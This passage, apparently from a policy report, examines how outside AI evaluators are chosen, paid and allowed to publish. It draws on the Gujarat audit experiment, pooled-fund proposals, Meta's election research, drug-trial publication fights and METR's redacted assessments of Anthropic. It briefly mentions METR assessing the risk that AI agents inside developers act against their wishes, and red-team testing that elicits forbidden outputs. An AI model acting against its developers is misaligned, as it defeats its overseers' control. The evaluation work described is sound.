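- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

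Under the old system, auditors reported compliance 29 percentage points more often than the engineers did. Under the reform, the gap fell by roughly 80%, to about 5 points. Some false reporting continued. For airborne particles, the auditors still reported 39% of the reformed group's readings as just below the limit, while the engineers found 14% in that range.

The data suggest that the reform changed how audit firms reported, rather than attracting more honest ones. Nine firms worked under both systems in the first year, and 15 did in the second. The same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant at a factory the researchers assigned to it than at one that hired it. These firms evidently knew how to report high readings, but they did so much less often when the factory chose and paid them.

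About six months after the last audit visits, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower in the reformed group than in the comparison group. Most of the improvement was in water pollution, and the researchers found no significant change in air pollution. The size of the drop depends partly on a few very dirty factories in the comparison group. Capping the most extreme readings reduces the drop to between 0.11 and 0.14, although the researchers had good reasons to think those readings were genuine.

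The share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed, because the dirtiest factories made most of the cuts in pollution. These factories faced the greatest risk of punishment if their pollution was reported accurately. When the regulator's own inspectors found pollution at more than ten times the limit, it threatened closure or cut off utilities over 70% of the time, compared with less than 10% for readings up to one and a half times the limit. Accurate reports therefore seem to have changed behaviour mainly where a penalty was likely, so AI evaluations may have less effect when no regulator is ready to act on them.

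### Which parts of the reform did the work

The researchers introduced the reform as a package because the sample was too small to test each part separately. Nobody can therefore say how much of the improvement came from random assignment, central payment, the higher fee or the back-checks.

The accuracy bonus was introduced a year after the rest of the reform, so the timing gives some indication of its effect. Reported pollution in the reformed group jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations at the start of the second year, but did not jump in the other group. The researchers did not randomise who received the bonus, however, so another change at the same time could have contributed. They also found tentative signs that back-checks improved accuracy on their own. When engineers began checking factories outside the reform, auditors who had just been checked there became more accurate.

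The inequality above helps explain why the parts probably depended on each other. Assigning auditors and paying them centrally brings p close to zero, since the factory can no longer dismiss its auditor. Back-checks raise q. Better pay raises L, because an auditor has more to lose if the regulator disqualifies it.

A higher fee without checking would probably have achieved little, because auditors could have pocketed it and continued as before. With back-checks alone, auditors would still have had a reason to be lenient, because they needed factories to rehire them. Assigning auditors at the old fee wouldn't have covered the cost of the measurements. A factory could still bribe an assigned auditor, but the bribe would have to outweigh the risk of a back-check.

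The experiment also found that auditors under the old system wrongly reported more than a quarter of readings as compliant, despite certification, limits on repeat audits and the threat of disqualification. Several AI proposals rely on similar rules.

The study lasted only two years, and Duflo and colleagues warn that results could weaken if the back-checkers began colluding with auditors. Pollution is also easier to re-check than most of what AI evaluators assess. A second team can repeat a test of whether a model writes working attack code and compare the scores. It has no similar way to check a judgement that a company's safeguards are adequate, though it can review the evidence and see whether it agrees.

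### How AI evaluators are paid now

Outside evaluation is still mostly voluntary, and the Frontier Model Forum (2025) said its members use it "where appropriate". Funding for it generally comes from philanthropists, the developers, or both, according to Brundage and colleagues.

As of 2025, METR took no payment from AI companies for evaluating their models. It relied on donations, though it did accept free access to models and credits towards the cost of running them. This removes the profit from V in the inequality, but METR still needs companies to keep giving it access and credits.

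Other evaluators charge the developer, as Accenture does with Anthropic. Brundage and colleagues loosely estimate that an outside assessment lasting a few weeks or months costs $300,000 to $600,000, a deeper one $1 million or more, and continuous oversight several million dollars a year. At these prices, losing one client could seriously damage a small evaluator.

The risk is greater if the evaluator also sells the client other services. Arthur Andersen earned millions of dollars in consulting fees from Enron, the energy company it audited, before Enron collapsed. US law now bars financial auditors from selling certain other services to the companies they audit. Kalkar and colleagues want AI evaluators to follow the same principle by not selling advice or repairs to the developers they assess. The rule would matter most for large consultancies, which have the most other services to sell.

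Government institutes don't need developers' fees. Brundage and colleagues report that the UK AI Security Institute has £66 million in annual funding and more than 100 technical staff, making it larger than any nonprofit evaluator they describe. Its US counterpart has far fewer resources. Both countries belong to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (2026), which has ten members and describes outside evaluators as crucial to trusted use of AI. Public bodies are therefore likely to supplement private evaluators rather than replace them, so private evaluators will still need funding.

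### Standards written by evaluators

The AI Evaluator Forum, which METR, Transluce, RAND and five other organisations founded in December 2025, has written a standard for individual evaluations called AEF-1. Under the standard, as Adan and colleagues summarise it, evaluators need adequate access, computing power and time, as well as control over their methods and how they present the results. According to Brundage and colleagues, it also bans payment that depends on the findings and requires evaluators to disclose conflicts of interest, including financial dependence. The disclosure rule suggests that AEF-1 doesn't ban such dependence, so a company can apparently still pay its evaluator. The payment rule prevents the crudest abuse, but evaluators can still fear losing the next contract.

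Brundage and colleagues describe four "AI Assurance Levels", which indicate how confident an auditor can be in its conclusions. The first is a short test of one system and matches the best of current practice. The second involves months of work, internal documents and staff interviews. The third requires years of continuous oversight, and the fourth is meant to detect even active attempts by a company to deceive its auditors.

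The independence rules become stricter at each level. The first level requires ordinary disclosure of conflicts. The second adds published terms of engagement, a range of clients, and waiting periods for staff who move between auditors and developers. The audited company may fund the audit at these two levels, but from the third level the money must come from someone else. The fourth adds several audit teams, selected independently.

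There seems to be little reason for separate payment to wait for the third level. Brundage and colleagues thought in January 2026 that this level might become feasible in early 2027 if large investments began soon, but the obstacles they describe are mostly technical, such as continuous monitoring of a company's computers. A pooled fund could pay for a three-week test just as easily. The Gujarat audits took about three days a year, yet a reform that changed who chose and paid the auditor, among other things, made them far more accurate. Brundage and colleagues call for progress on new payment models by the end of 2026 but don't recommend one, because there is little evidence on which would work best.

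It is also difficult for an AI evaluator to spread its income over many clients, because few companies build the most advanced models. In other fields, auditors often treat a client that supplies 10% or 15% of their fees as a possible threat to independence. An evaluator with five AI clients paying equal fees would get 20% from each, and it would need at least seven to stay below 15%. Brundage and colleagues accept that AI may need a higher threshold, or that evaluators may have to take on other kinds of work.

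*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, a September 2026 paper on evaluators who work inside a developer's offices, recommends agreeing on the evaluators' independence before they start. In small early examples, one METR employee spent three weeks at Anthropic in March 2026, and staff from METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI that summer. The paper recommends continuous assessments instead, with a detailed public report at least every quarter.

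Working continuously inside a company would let evaluators learn much more, but it could also bind them more closely to their host. Duflo and colleagues cite earlier research suggesting that auditors deeply involved in a client's interests find it psychologically impossible to stay impartial. Their own results suggest that better incentives can overcome much of this bias. But separate payment may help less with embedded evaluators, who may share an office with the company's staff for months, than it did with the Gujarat auditors, who spent about three days a year at each factory.

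### Pooled funds

*A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, July 2025) proposes that the leading AI companies pay into a common fund, which would select and pay the assessors. Each company might contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. A company spending $40 billion would owe $20 million, and the largest companies at the time would each have owed about $10 million to $50 million. An independent nonprofit would run the fund with advice from industry and civil society, and assessors would rotate between companies after a set period.

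Brundage and colleagues estimate that a single $10 million contribution would pay for at least 16 short assessments. The companies can therefore easily afford the fund, but Koivula and Tlaie rely on them to join voluntarily and suggest that the Frontier Model Forum start it by recruiting the founding members and raising the first money. A developer that expected bad results could refuse to join or could leave later, either of which would be illegal for a factory in the reformed group.

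In November 2026, Kalkar and colleagues proposed requiring companies to pay for evaluations. A public or nonprofit oversight body would decide which organisations qualify as evaluators, and a separately governed administrator would collect the companies' fees and assign the work. Neither companies nor evaluators would help govern the administrator. A company could object to an evaluator because of a documented conflict of interest or a lack of qualifications, but could not choose its own.

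Some regulators already make companies pay for reviews without letting them choose the reviewer. US drug companies have paid fees towards the Food and Drug Administration's review of their products since 1992. Britain's financial regulator can appoint an outside expert to review a firm and charge the firm for it, although it sometimes lets the firm make the appointment.

The proposals keep different parts of the Gujarat reform:

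| | Who chooses the evaluator | Who pays | Are there random re-checks? | What rewards accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat experiment | Random draw | Central pool, at a flat rate | Yes, 20% of readings | Higher pay in the second year |
| Brundage and colleagues, levels 1 and 2 | The company, on standard terms | The company may pay, but not by result | No, but an oversight body could inspect audits | Poor work could cost accreditation |
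| Brundage and colleagues, levels 3 and 4 | Independent selection at level 4 | Someone other than the company | No, but an oversight body could inspect audits | Poor work could cost accreditation |
| Koivula and Tlaie | The fund | Voluntary pool | No | Nothing specific |
| Kalkar and colleagues | The fund's administrator, by competition or rotation | Compulsory pool, in agreed stages | Yes, for a sample of assessments | Good work improves the chance of more |

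Kalkar and colleagues' proposal comes closest to the Gujarat experiment but differs in several ways. Their oversight body would review random assessments, along with the most consequential ones and any that attracted credible complaints. It would first inspect the evaluator's work and might then order more testing, whereas the Gujarat engineers repeated every selected reading. A reserve in the fund would pay for repeat tests, and neither the companies nor the original evaluator could block them. Spending some of that reserve on routine, unannounced repeats would bring the system closer to the one that worked in Gujarat.

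They also set no flat fee. Evaluators would submit priced plans, and the administrator would compare costs only among plans that met its technical and security requirements. A single rate would make little sense when one assessment costs $300,000 and another several million dollars. But price competition contributed to the problems in Gujarat, so the administrator would have to reject bids too low to pay for the promised tests.

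None of the AI proposals pays evaluators more for accuracy. Kalkar and colleagues want payment to follow agreed stages of work and oppose paying extra for finding more failures, which would create a bias in the other direction. A bonus like Gujarat's would avoid that problem because it rewards agreement with a second measurement, whether the results are good or bad. It would suit tests with a numerical score, but broader judgements about safety have no reliable second measurement.

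Random assignment is the feature most likely to disappear, but drawing evaluators at random from qualified applicants would prevent a fund from favouring lenient ones. Without a random draw, evaluators who no longer need to please a company may try to please the fund, and an administrator who wants to avoid quarrels with the industry could quietly choose the lenient ones. Kalkar and colleagues allow rotation where several evaluators qualify, which offers some of the same protection if the order is fixed in advance.

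### What the new laws require

American states have begun to regulate evaluators, mostly by deciding who may do the work. California passed a law in September 2026 under which the state will approve organisations that show expertise, independence and documented methods, but the law doesn't require developers to use them. Connecticut is starting a pilot with up to five approved evaluators, and companies that pass can use the result as supporting evidence in civil cases.

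The Illinois law is stronger because its audits are compulsory. The auditors must be financially independent, but the law requires each large developer to "annually retain a third party", so the company still hires its own auditor. A bill introduced in Congress in July 2026 would require assessments every six months by evaluators licensed through the Department of Commerce.

Licensing can keep out incompetent evaluators, but it does much less to prevent leniency, because a company can still shop among the licensed ones. Certification didn't prevent leniency in Gujarat, where all the auditors were certified. The simplest improvement to a law like Illinois's would be to let a public body assign the auditor and collect the fee, even if nothing else about the audit changed.

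### Whether there are enough evaluators

The main practical objection to strict separation is that very few people can do this work. Brundage and colleagues estimate that specialised nonprofits and government institutes employed a few hundred people full time on evaluating the most advanced AI. They put METR's staff at 21 to 50 and Apollo Research's at 15 to 20. Many other experts work for the developers or recently did.

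This shortage is a serious objection to strict rules about evaluators' shareholdings and past jobs, but a weak one to separate payment. Paying METR or Apollo from a common fund would not disqualify any of their staff. The same people could run the same tests, but the company could no longer choose them or set their fee.

The shortage of evaluators limits random assignment. If only two organisations can test whether a model would help someone make a biological weapon, choosing between them at random is a weak safeguard. A fund could still hire one to do the work and the other to re-check part of it. Repeating a fifth of the tests would add roughly a fifth to the testing workload if the repeats take as much work as the originals, which would be hard but possible for a small field.

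Changing evaluators constantly would also waste scarce expertise, because each new team has to learn how the company works. Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments of more than a year where that learning takes a long time. A long assignment is less risky when the company can't end it early. The evaluators may still grow friendly with the staff, but they don't have to worry about renewal after every report.

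The field can also recruit evaluators from groups it now overlooks. Brundage and colleagues suggest training academic researchers, who already have many of the necessary skills, and combining specialist evaluators with large accounting or security firms. Recent employees of a developer could do narrow technical tasks under an independent lead auditor. Kalkar and colleagues would set aside part of their fund for training and new entrants, and would approve evaluators for particular kinds of work so that small organisations don't have to be able to test everything.

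Better terms may also attract more people. In Gujarat, the reformed system had more interested auditors than it needed in both years, probably because it paid properly. But higher pay cannot produce experienced AI evaluators in a few months, and Illinois's compulsory audits begin in 2028. If the law requires more audits than competent people can carry out, companies will hire whoever is available, and some of those auditors will skip steps. A legislature could reduce that risk by requiring fewer audits at first and immediately separating auditors' pay from the companies they audit.

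## Who controls access to data and models, and the right to publish

A common fund would stop AI companies from hiring and paying their own evaluators, but the companies would still hold the models, internal records and user data that evaluators need. Researchers who have never taken a company's money may still need the company to approve their study, supply the data and agree to publication. They may also have to worry about being sued or losing future access. Michael Wagner, a professor of journalism and mass communication at the University of Wisconsin-Madison, calls this "independence by permission". These researchers can do honest work, but only while the company allows it.

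### The Meta 2020 election study

Wagner coined the phrase after observing a project in which Meta let academics study how Facebook and Instagram affected people's politics during the 2020 US election. According to CJR's *Meta let researchers study whether it stokes polarization. The results were polarizing* (2023), Meta provided $20 million for the research but did not pay the academics, who had chosen not to take its money because they expected intense scrutiny. Talia Stroud and Joshua Tucker led the outside team and chose its 15 other members. Wagner spent more than 500 hours in the project's meetings, read its emails and drafts, and interviewed people on both sides.

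In *Examining the Meta 2020 US Election Research Partnership*, Hendrix (2023) interviewed Wagner about how the project worked. The academics had the final say over methods, interpretation and wording, and every paper had an academic as lead author. Some of the academics were longstanding critics of Meta. Under the original rules, Meta's executives could not see results until a few weeks before publication.

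Every experimental design needed Meta's approval, and the company could refuse anything that threatened users' privacy or broke a legal obligation, as Bak-Coleman and colleagues note. Meta agreed to experiments that showed people posts in chronological order or had them deactivate their accounts. But it refused when some academics wanted to invent new features and test whether these reduced polarisation or false beliefs. The project could therefore study the effects of Facebook's existing features, but not whether a different design would work better.

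Refusing Meta's money also limited the academics' access to data. Academics who work with social media companies often become temporary employees, which lets them see the raw data on individual users. Those in this project declined, so Meta's researchers handled the data for them, sometimes running an analysis on a shared screen while the academics watched. They could check the code, but they could not explore the data on their own computers as they normally would.

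One team asked Meta for data on who follows whom, and Meta refused. After *Science* had accepted the team's paper, a Meta researcher said that the team could have used network data after all, and that another paper in the project was using some. Wagner could not tell whether this was a misunderstanding or deliberate withholding. Former employees had told him that Meta's researchers would answer precise questions truthfully but were unlikely to volunteer anything. If so, outsiders could miss important data because they did not know what to ask for.

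Meta's researchers also influenced which papers came out first. They recommended starting with the experiments, which they had told Wagner were the least likely to find large effects. The academics agreed to this order, and there were innocent reasons for it, since the experiments were easier to analyse and more likely to get into a leading journal. The first four papers appeared in July 2023, and the three experiments among them found no detectable change in polarisation.

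In *Groundbreaking Studies Could Help Answer the Thorniest Questions About Social Media*, Nick Clegg, Meta's president of global affairs, wrote that the academics had "full operational and intellectual independence" and that Meta had no authority to restrict their findings. He presented the results as further signs that Facebook's main features do not by themselves cause harmful polarisation. Wagner, some of the academics and the editors of *Science* objected that Meta was overstating the papers' findings. The experiments lasted only about three months, in the middle of an election campaign, when people's views are especially hard to change.

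The academics had some power over publicity. Meta wanted to release Clegg's statement before the papers came out, but waited after Stroud and Tucker objected. Meta also asked *Science* to add a question mark to the headline "Wired to Split", and the journal declined.

Wagner concluded that the studies were rigorous and trustworthy, but the project was not a model for others. Wagner's conditions for truly independent research include some funding from outside the company, access to the raw data and a say in which work comes first. The project lacked the first two and only partly met the third. Its main safeguard, that the academics worked unpaid, would also be hard to copy because they could get research assistants and even a public relations firm through their universities, which researchers in many countries could not.

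Bak-Coleman and colleagues also question how the project judged its results. One experiment found that leaving Facebook reduced votes for Donald Trump by 2.6%, with a p-value of 0.015. (A p-value is the probability of a result at least this large if there were no real effect, and researchers usually call a result significant if its p-value is below 0.05.) After a correction for the number of outcomes tested, the p-value rose to 0.076, so the effect no longer counted as significant. Meta's earlier research on the benefits of its products had used looser standards. The correction is good practice, and the academics chose their own methods, so this is weak evidence of interference. But Meta benefits if researchers apply strict standards only when they study its products' harms.

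### Changes to Facebook during the experiment

CJR reports that people given a chronological feed in the experiment saw many more posts from untrustworthy sources than people with Facebook's usual algorithm. The paper did not discuss the 63 temporary measures against harmful content that Meta had introduced around the election, so readers could easily conclude that the algorithm itself protects people from misinformation. Bak-Coleman and colleagues compare the temporary measures to fitting air filters to factories only while someone is measuring their pollution.

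In September 2024, *Science* published a follow-up analysis by Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues, *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* It found that the emergency measures had reduced misinformation in the control group, which used the usual algorithm. The comparison therefore made the algorithm look better than it would have in normal times.

The original authors stood by their results and noted that they had warned a different algorithm could produce different ones. Meta responded that it had announced emergency election measures in 2020. Both replies have some merit. The paper may have correctly measured the feed that Facebook was running at the time, and the follow-up did not overturn its findings about polarisation. But readers could not tell from the paper how unusual that feed was. The academics' control over the wording did little to help, because a company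 that runs the platform can change what an experiment measures while it is under way.

By July 2024, the project had published only five of its roughly 16 planned papers. *The Politics of Social Media Research* (Hendrix and Barrett, 2024) reports that Meta had no plans to allow similar research on the 2024 election. Meta was also about to close CrowdTangle, a tool many outsiders used to follow what was spreading on Facebook.

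### Data that outsiders cannot check

An earlier Meta project shows that a company can mislead researchers without intending to. Academics in a programme called Social Science One waited almost two years for data on the links that Facebook users shared. After they had published several papers, the data turned out to be missing nearly half of the users they should have covered. Bak-Coleman and colleagues found no sign that this was deliberate. But the academics had no second source to check the data against, so even careful work could lead them to publish wrong results.

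An agreement can also leave gaps in the data. In a more recent project with the Center for Open Science, a nonprofit that promotes transparent research, Meta agreed to give four labs data about teenage users. The labs could not ask for the specific content those teenagers had seen, so they cannot detect harm from it. Meta's internal research suggests that this content matters. It found that material close to promoting eating disorders made up 10.5% of what teenagers with body image problems saw, compared with 3.3% for other teenagers.

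### Drug companies and the right to publish

Medicine has a longer history of sponsors controlling publication. In 1987, Betty Dong, a clinical pharmacist at the University of California, San Francisco, agreed to compare the thyroid drug Synthroid with three cheaper versions. Synthroid's manufacturer paid for the study under a contract that barred Dong from publishing without the company's written consent. By the end of 1990, Dong's team had found that the four products were interchangeable. The finding was bad for the manufacturer, by then owned by Boots, because it gave patients little reason to pay more for Synthroid.

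Boots spent years attacking the study. The medical journal *JAMA* accepted Dong's paper and planned to publish it in January 1995, but Boots invoked the contract and threatened to sue. The university said it would not defend the researchers in court, so Dong withdrew the paper. A Boots employee then published a reanalysis of the same data that reached the opposite conclusion. *JAMA* published Dong's paper in April 1997, after the *Wall Street Journal* had reported the dispute. Dong's team estimated that switching to the other products could save US patients $356 million a year.

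The clause requiring the company's consent to publish stopped the paper, because Dong could not risk breaking it without the university's support. Cutting off funding would not have stopped the paper, since the company had already paid for the study.

*Constraints on Publication Rights in Industry-Initiated Clinical Trials* (Gøtzsche et al., 2006) examined the protocols of 44 company-initiated trials that ethics committees in Copenhagen had approved in 1994 and 1995. Forty of them (91%) restricted the investigators' right to publish. In 22, the sponsor owned the data, had to approve the manuscript, or both. These figures do not show how often companies used their powers. None of the published articles mentioned the restrictions, so readers could not have known about them.

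### What pre-registration changes

Pre-registration, which means publicly recording a study's questions and methods before anyone knows the results, makes a blocked paper easier to notice. Oostrom's evidence that pre-registration reduces the effect of sponsorship came from a sample in which few trials were registered. *Preregistration and Credibility of Clinical Trials* (Decker and Ottaviani, 2023) examined a much larger set of 4,810 drug trials, most of them sponsored by companies. Investigators registered 3,604 of these trials by the day the trial began and the rest later.

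Their test uses the 0.05 threshold for significance. A p-value of 0.049 is hardly stronger evidence than one of 0.051, so honest reporting should produce about as many results just on one side of the line as on the other. An excess on the significant side suggests that investigators tried different analyses until one succeeded, or left out results that fell short. To make a jump easier to detect, Decker and Ottaviani converted each p-value into a z-score:

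z = −Φ⁻¹(p / 2)

Here Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function, and a p-value of 0.05 corresponds to a z-score of 1.96. Among the trials registered late, results were 54% more common just above 1.96 than just below it. The trials registered on time showed no significant jump.

The excess appeared only in primary outcomes, which usually determine whether a drug counts as a success. Secondary outcomes, where investigators had less to gain, showed no jump in either group. The difference between the groups remained when Decker and Ottaviani compared trials with the same sponsor. Blinding, independent monitoring committees and investigators from outside the company had no comparable effect.

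This is good evidence that pre-registration goes with more honest reporting, but it does not prove cause and effect. Nobody assigned trials to register early or late, and more careful researchers may be more likely to register on time. The test could cover only the 9.5% of eligible trials that had reported an exact p-value, and the others may have worse problems. Studies in economics have found little benefit from registration alone, although trials with a complete analysis plan seem to do better.

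Some patterns that look like concealment have an innocent explanation. *P-hacking in clinical trials and how incentives shape the distribution of results* (Adda, Decker and Ottaviani, 2020) found that 45.7% of results in company-sponsored phase II trials were significant, compared with 70.6% in the larger phase III trials that usually follow. More than half of the increase arose because companies stopped testing drugs that had done badly. This explained almost all of the increase at the ten largest companies but less at smaller ones.

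An AI evaluator could register its main tests, its standard for failure and its publication date before seeing any results. If the report never appeared, outsiders would know to ask about it. But registration would not show whether the company had privately tried the same tests beforehand, or had changed the system during the evaluation. The Meta election studies were pre-registered, but pre-registration did not alert readers to the 63 measures.

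### METR's assessment of Anthropic

In AI, the fullest test of an evaluator's right to disagree came in November 2026, when METR reported on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) says that METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, who interviewed about fifteen employees and examined data on headcount, computing power and the use of AI. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes METR as saying it also saw test scores for internal models and forecasts for a future one. As usual, METR took no fee.

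METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR was very uncertain about this figure and would not have been surprised if the true one were 1.3 or 3 times. It also guessed that AI was responsible for most of the increase, perhaps 80%.

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The report states that the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did so because the information could help other developers move faster. METR could still freely publish its main conclusions about risk and disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on them. The report includes a table of the important evidence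 METR could and could not discuss.

The evidence that remained public is weaker and centres on an index of benchmark scores, which had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other ways of analysing the scores gave 1.1 to 2.9 times, and including other companies' models gave 1.4. Mowshowitz, who writes an AI newsletter, infers that METR had a stronger case than it could publish. He may be right, but METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and outsiders cannot check whether they would have reached the same one as METR. The redactions also covered METR's analysis of possible bottlenecks, which would help readers judge whether the acceleration is likely to continue.

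METR also used its access to criticise a report that Anthropic had published in August. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public version with the private one that METR read. In the public version, Anthropic said AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of ...". In the private version, its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but added that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the private indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

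This matters because Anthropic has a safety threshold for dramatic acceleration of its research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the company's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed an early warning threshold. Without the private report, an outsider would have had much less basis for saying so. In an amended securities filing five days after the review, Anthropic said it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It attributed this to its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not to what it had observed in current ones.

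METR had worked under much worse terms only weeks earlier. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) disclosed that Anthropic could veto the review or redact any part of it. Anthropic did neither, and the reviewers made only minor changes in response to its comments. Still, an unused veto can influence what reviewers write, because they know the company could use it.

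Contract terms do not fully explain METR's willingness to disagree. In May, METR (2026) had already published a review finding that an earlier Anthropic report did not adequately support its conclusion about the same risk, partly because the report relied on a staff survey that provided little evidence. METR is also well known, so silencing it would have attracted a lot of attention. A right to publish is probably more valuable to a small evaluator that few journalists would notice.

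The November case is good evidence that a contract can let an evaluator publicly contradict its host, but it does not yet show that such a contract would survive a more serious dispute. METR agreed with Anthropic that the immediate risk was low. A harder test would come if an evaluator concluded that a company should not release a model it was about to sell. METR would also need Anthropic's permission to return.

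Redaction can be more limited. Earlier in 2026, METR assessed the risk that AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI would act against their developers' wishes. The companies could decide which non-public evidence METR disclosed but had no editorial control, according to backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) states that the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions, except where noted. Readers could therefore give that report more weight than one whose main evidence they could not see.

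### Lawsuits and lost access

Researchers who work without a company's permission avoid these contracts but face other risks. After Elon Musk bought Twitter, now X, the Center for Countering Digital Hate collected public posts and reported a rise in hate speech. X sued the group. A judge dismissed the case in 2024, but many researchers could not risk such a lawsuit. Bak-Coleman and colleagues report that X also told some academics to delete all the data they had gathered through its official tools or pay $42,000 a month. Facebook disabled the accounts of New York University researchers who were studying political advertising with data that volunteers had given them.

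Researchers who use a company's official data service and also collect public posts independently may hesitate to publish the independent work, even if the company has never threatened them, because it could cut off the service. Some agreements also require researchers to delete their copies of anything the company has removed from its platform. This protects users' privacy, but it leaves researchers with fewer examples of the worst content, so they will underestimate how common it was.

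AI researchers have a similar problem, because testing a model's safeguards often means trying to make it produce things that its terms of use forbid. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), by Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, proposes that companies promise not to sue researchers who test their systems in good faith and follow rules for disclosing what they find, and not to suspend those researchers' accounts. Both promises are necessary because a researcher protected from lawsuits still can't test a model without an account. To prevent abuse, an independent body such as a university could decide who qualifies.

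US law offers researchers only partial protection. Since 2022, the Justice Department has had a policy of not prosecuting good-faith security research under the main federal hacking law, but this does not stop companies from suing. It is also unclear how far the policy covers tests for bias or harmful advice, which are not security flaws in the usual sense.

### Contract terms that protect a critic

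The cases above suggest what an evaluator or academic should ask for before starting work:

| Term | Problem it addresses |
|---|---|
| The company cannot veto publication | Boots used its right of consent to block Dong's paper |
| The company has a fixed time to review the draft, and can remove only specified confidential facts | Anthropic could redact any non-public information |
| The partner can say what the company withheld and whether it mattered | None of the drug trial articles disclosed the sponsor's powers |
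| The partner can publish a record of refused requests and of changes to the system during the study | Readers of the Meta paper did not know about the emergency measures |
| The company will not sue over good-faith testing or end access early because of a finding | Researchers may avoid publishing criticism if it could cost them their data |

A ban on vetoes achieves little without a review deadline, because a company can delay a report until it no longer matters. US universities commonly give sponsors 30 to 60 days to comment on a paper. An AI evaluator may need a shorter deadline, since a company could release a model and replace it within a few months. If the company misses the deadline, the partner should be free to publish.

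The hardest contract term to write is the definition of confidential facts. Some secrecy is justified, but a company can also call a fact commercially sensitive because it is embarrassing. Under METR's November terms, Anthropic decided what to redact. A contract could instead list the permitted grounds for redaction and let an outside arbiter with access to the full report settle disputes. The arbiter would need to keep secrets but not be an expert evaluator.

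When a company redacts something important, a government body could still read it. Mowshowitz supports a proposal that Congress subpoena Anthropic for the full METR report. A better arrangement would give a regulator the unredacted version automatically, so the company could keep information from competitors without keeping it from the authorities.

### Access guaranteed by law

The European Union's Digital Services Act gives researchers a stronger right to data than any contract, because a platform cannot simply withdraw it. The law covers online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Since October 2025, researchers have been able to apply to a national regulator for non-public data to study risks such as threats to elections or children's health. They must be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding and make their results freely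 available.

The regulator decides whether the researchers qualify, and the platform must then provide the data. The platform has 15 days to ask for changes, and can do so only if it does not have the data or if sharing them would seriously endanger security or confidential information. It must also suggest an alternative. The academics working with Meta had no such protection when the company refused their request for network data.

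Regulators can punish companies that refuse to give researchers access to data. In December 2025, the European Commission fined X €120 million under the Digital Services Act, partly for obstructing researchers' access to public data. But companies still prepare the data themselves, so researchers could again receive a faulty dataset like Social Science One's. Bak-Coleman and colleagues say such errors may recur as requests under the law become more common.

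The Act gives researchers no general right to test AI models before release or to read a developer's internal records. A separate law, the EU's AI Act, lets the Commission demand access to the most capable models and appoint independent experts to evaluate them. The Commission rather than the company then chooses the evaluators, but researchers it does not appoint still need the developer's permission.

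## What advisory boards can force a company to do

The right to publish matters most to evaluators and academics, whose work ends in a report. Members of an external advisory body mostly advise the company directly. They may see its plans early and tell executives exactly what is wrong, but the executives can ignore the advice. Members' power to respond depends on rules that the company usually writes before the first meeting.

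### The rules that give a board its power

In *How to design an AI ethics board*, Schuett, Reuel and Carlier (2023) write that an AI company can choose the board's first members itself or leave the choice to a separate committee. They generally prefer the committee. They would let the board choose later members, because a company that fills every vacancy can gradually change the board's direction. They would allow members to be removed only by a special majority and for a reason such as breaking the board's code of conduct, never because of how they voted.

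A company that pays a board directly can use the money as leverage. Paying the board through a trust that the company funds several years in advance weakens that leverage, at least until the trust needs more money.

Boards can also sit inside or outside the company. Employees on an internal board learn more about what the company is doing, but senior managers can disband the board at any time, and members who oppose them risk their careers. An external board learns less and depends more on what the company chooses to show it, but a contract can oblige the company to follow its decisions.

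A company can defy even a binding decision by its advisory board. The worst legal consequence is liability for breach of contract, so a company expecting to earn $50 million from a product could pay a $10 million penalty and launch anyway. The contract might also let the company's directors override the advisory board if they match its majority, so that only a unanimous vote of the directors could defeat a unanimous objection.

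A board without binding powers can publish its advice if its rules allow it, and its members can threaten to resign. But a board that meets only when the company calls a meeting can't respond to an emergency, and one that can't vote unless nearly every member is present will often do nothing.

Three other rules matter a great deal in practice: which plans the company must bring to the board, whether it must respond to the board's advice, and who can close the board down.

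Schuett and colleagues reason from general principles and a handful of existing boards rather than testing any of this. They usually say that how much an option would reduce risk depends on the other options. They expect binding powers to make a board more effective, which is plausible, but they knew of only one board that had such powers, and it ruled on social media posts. No one has run an experiment on advisory boards like the Gujarat experiment on auditors, so the evidence consists of individual cases.

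### Google, DeepMind, Axon and Meta

In March 2019 Google announced an eight-member council of outsiders to advise it on AI, but Google's employees had more power over the council's future than its members did. The council was to meet four times a year and publish a summary of its discussions. Google chose all the members. Its employees petitioned against one of them, Kay Coles James, president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, and another, the privacy researcher Alessandro Acquisti, resigned publicly. Google closed the council about a week after announcing it, before it had advised on anything.

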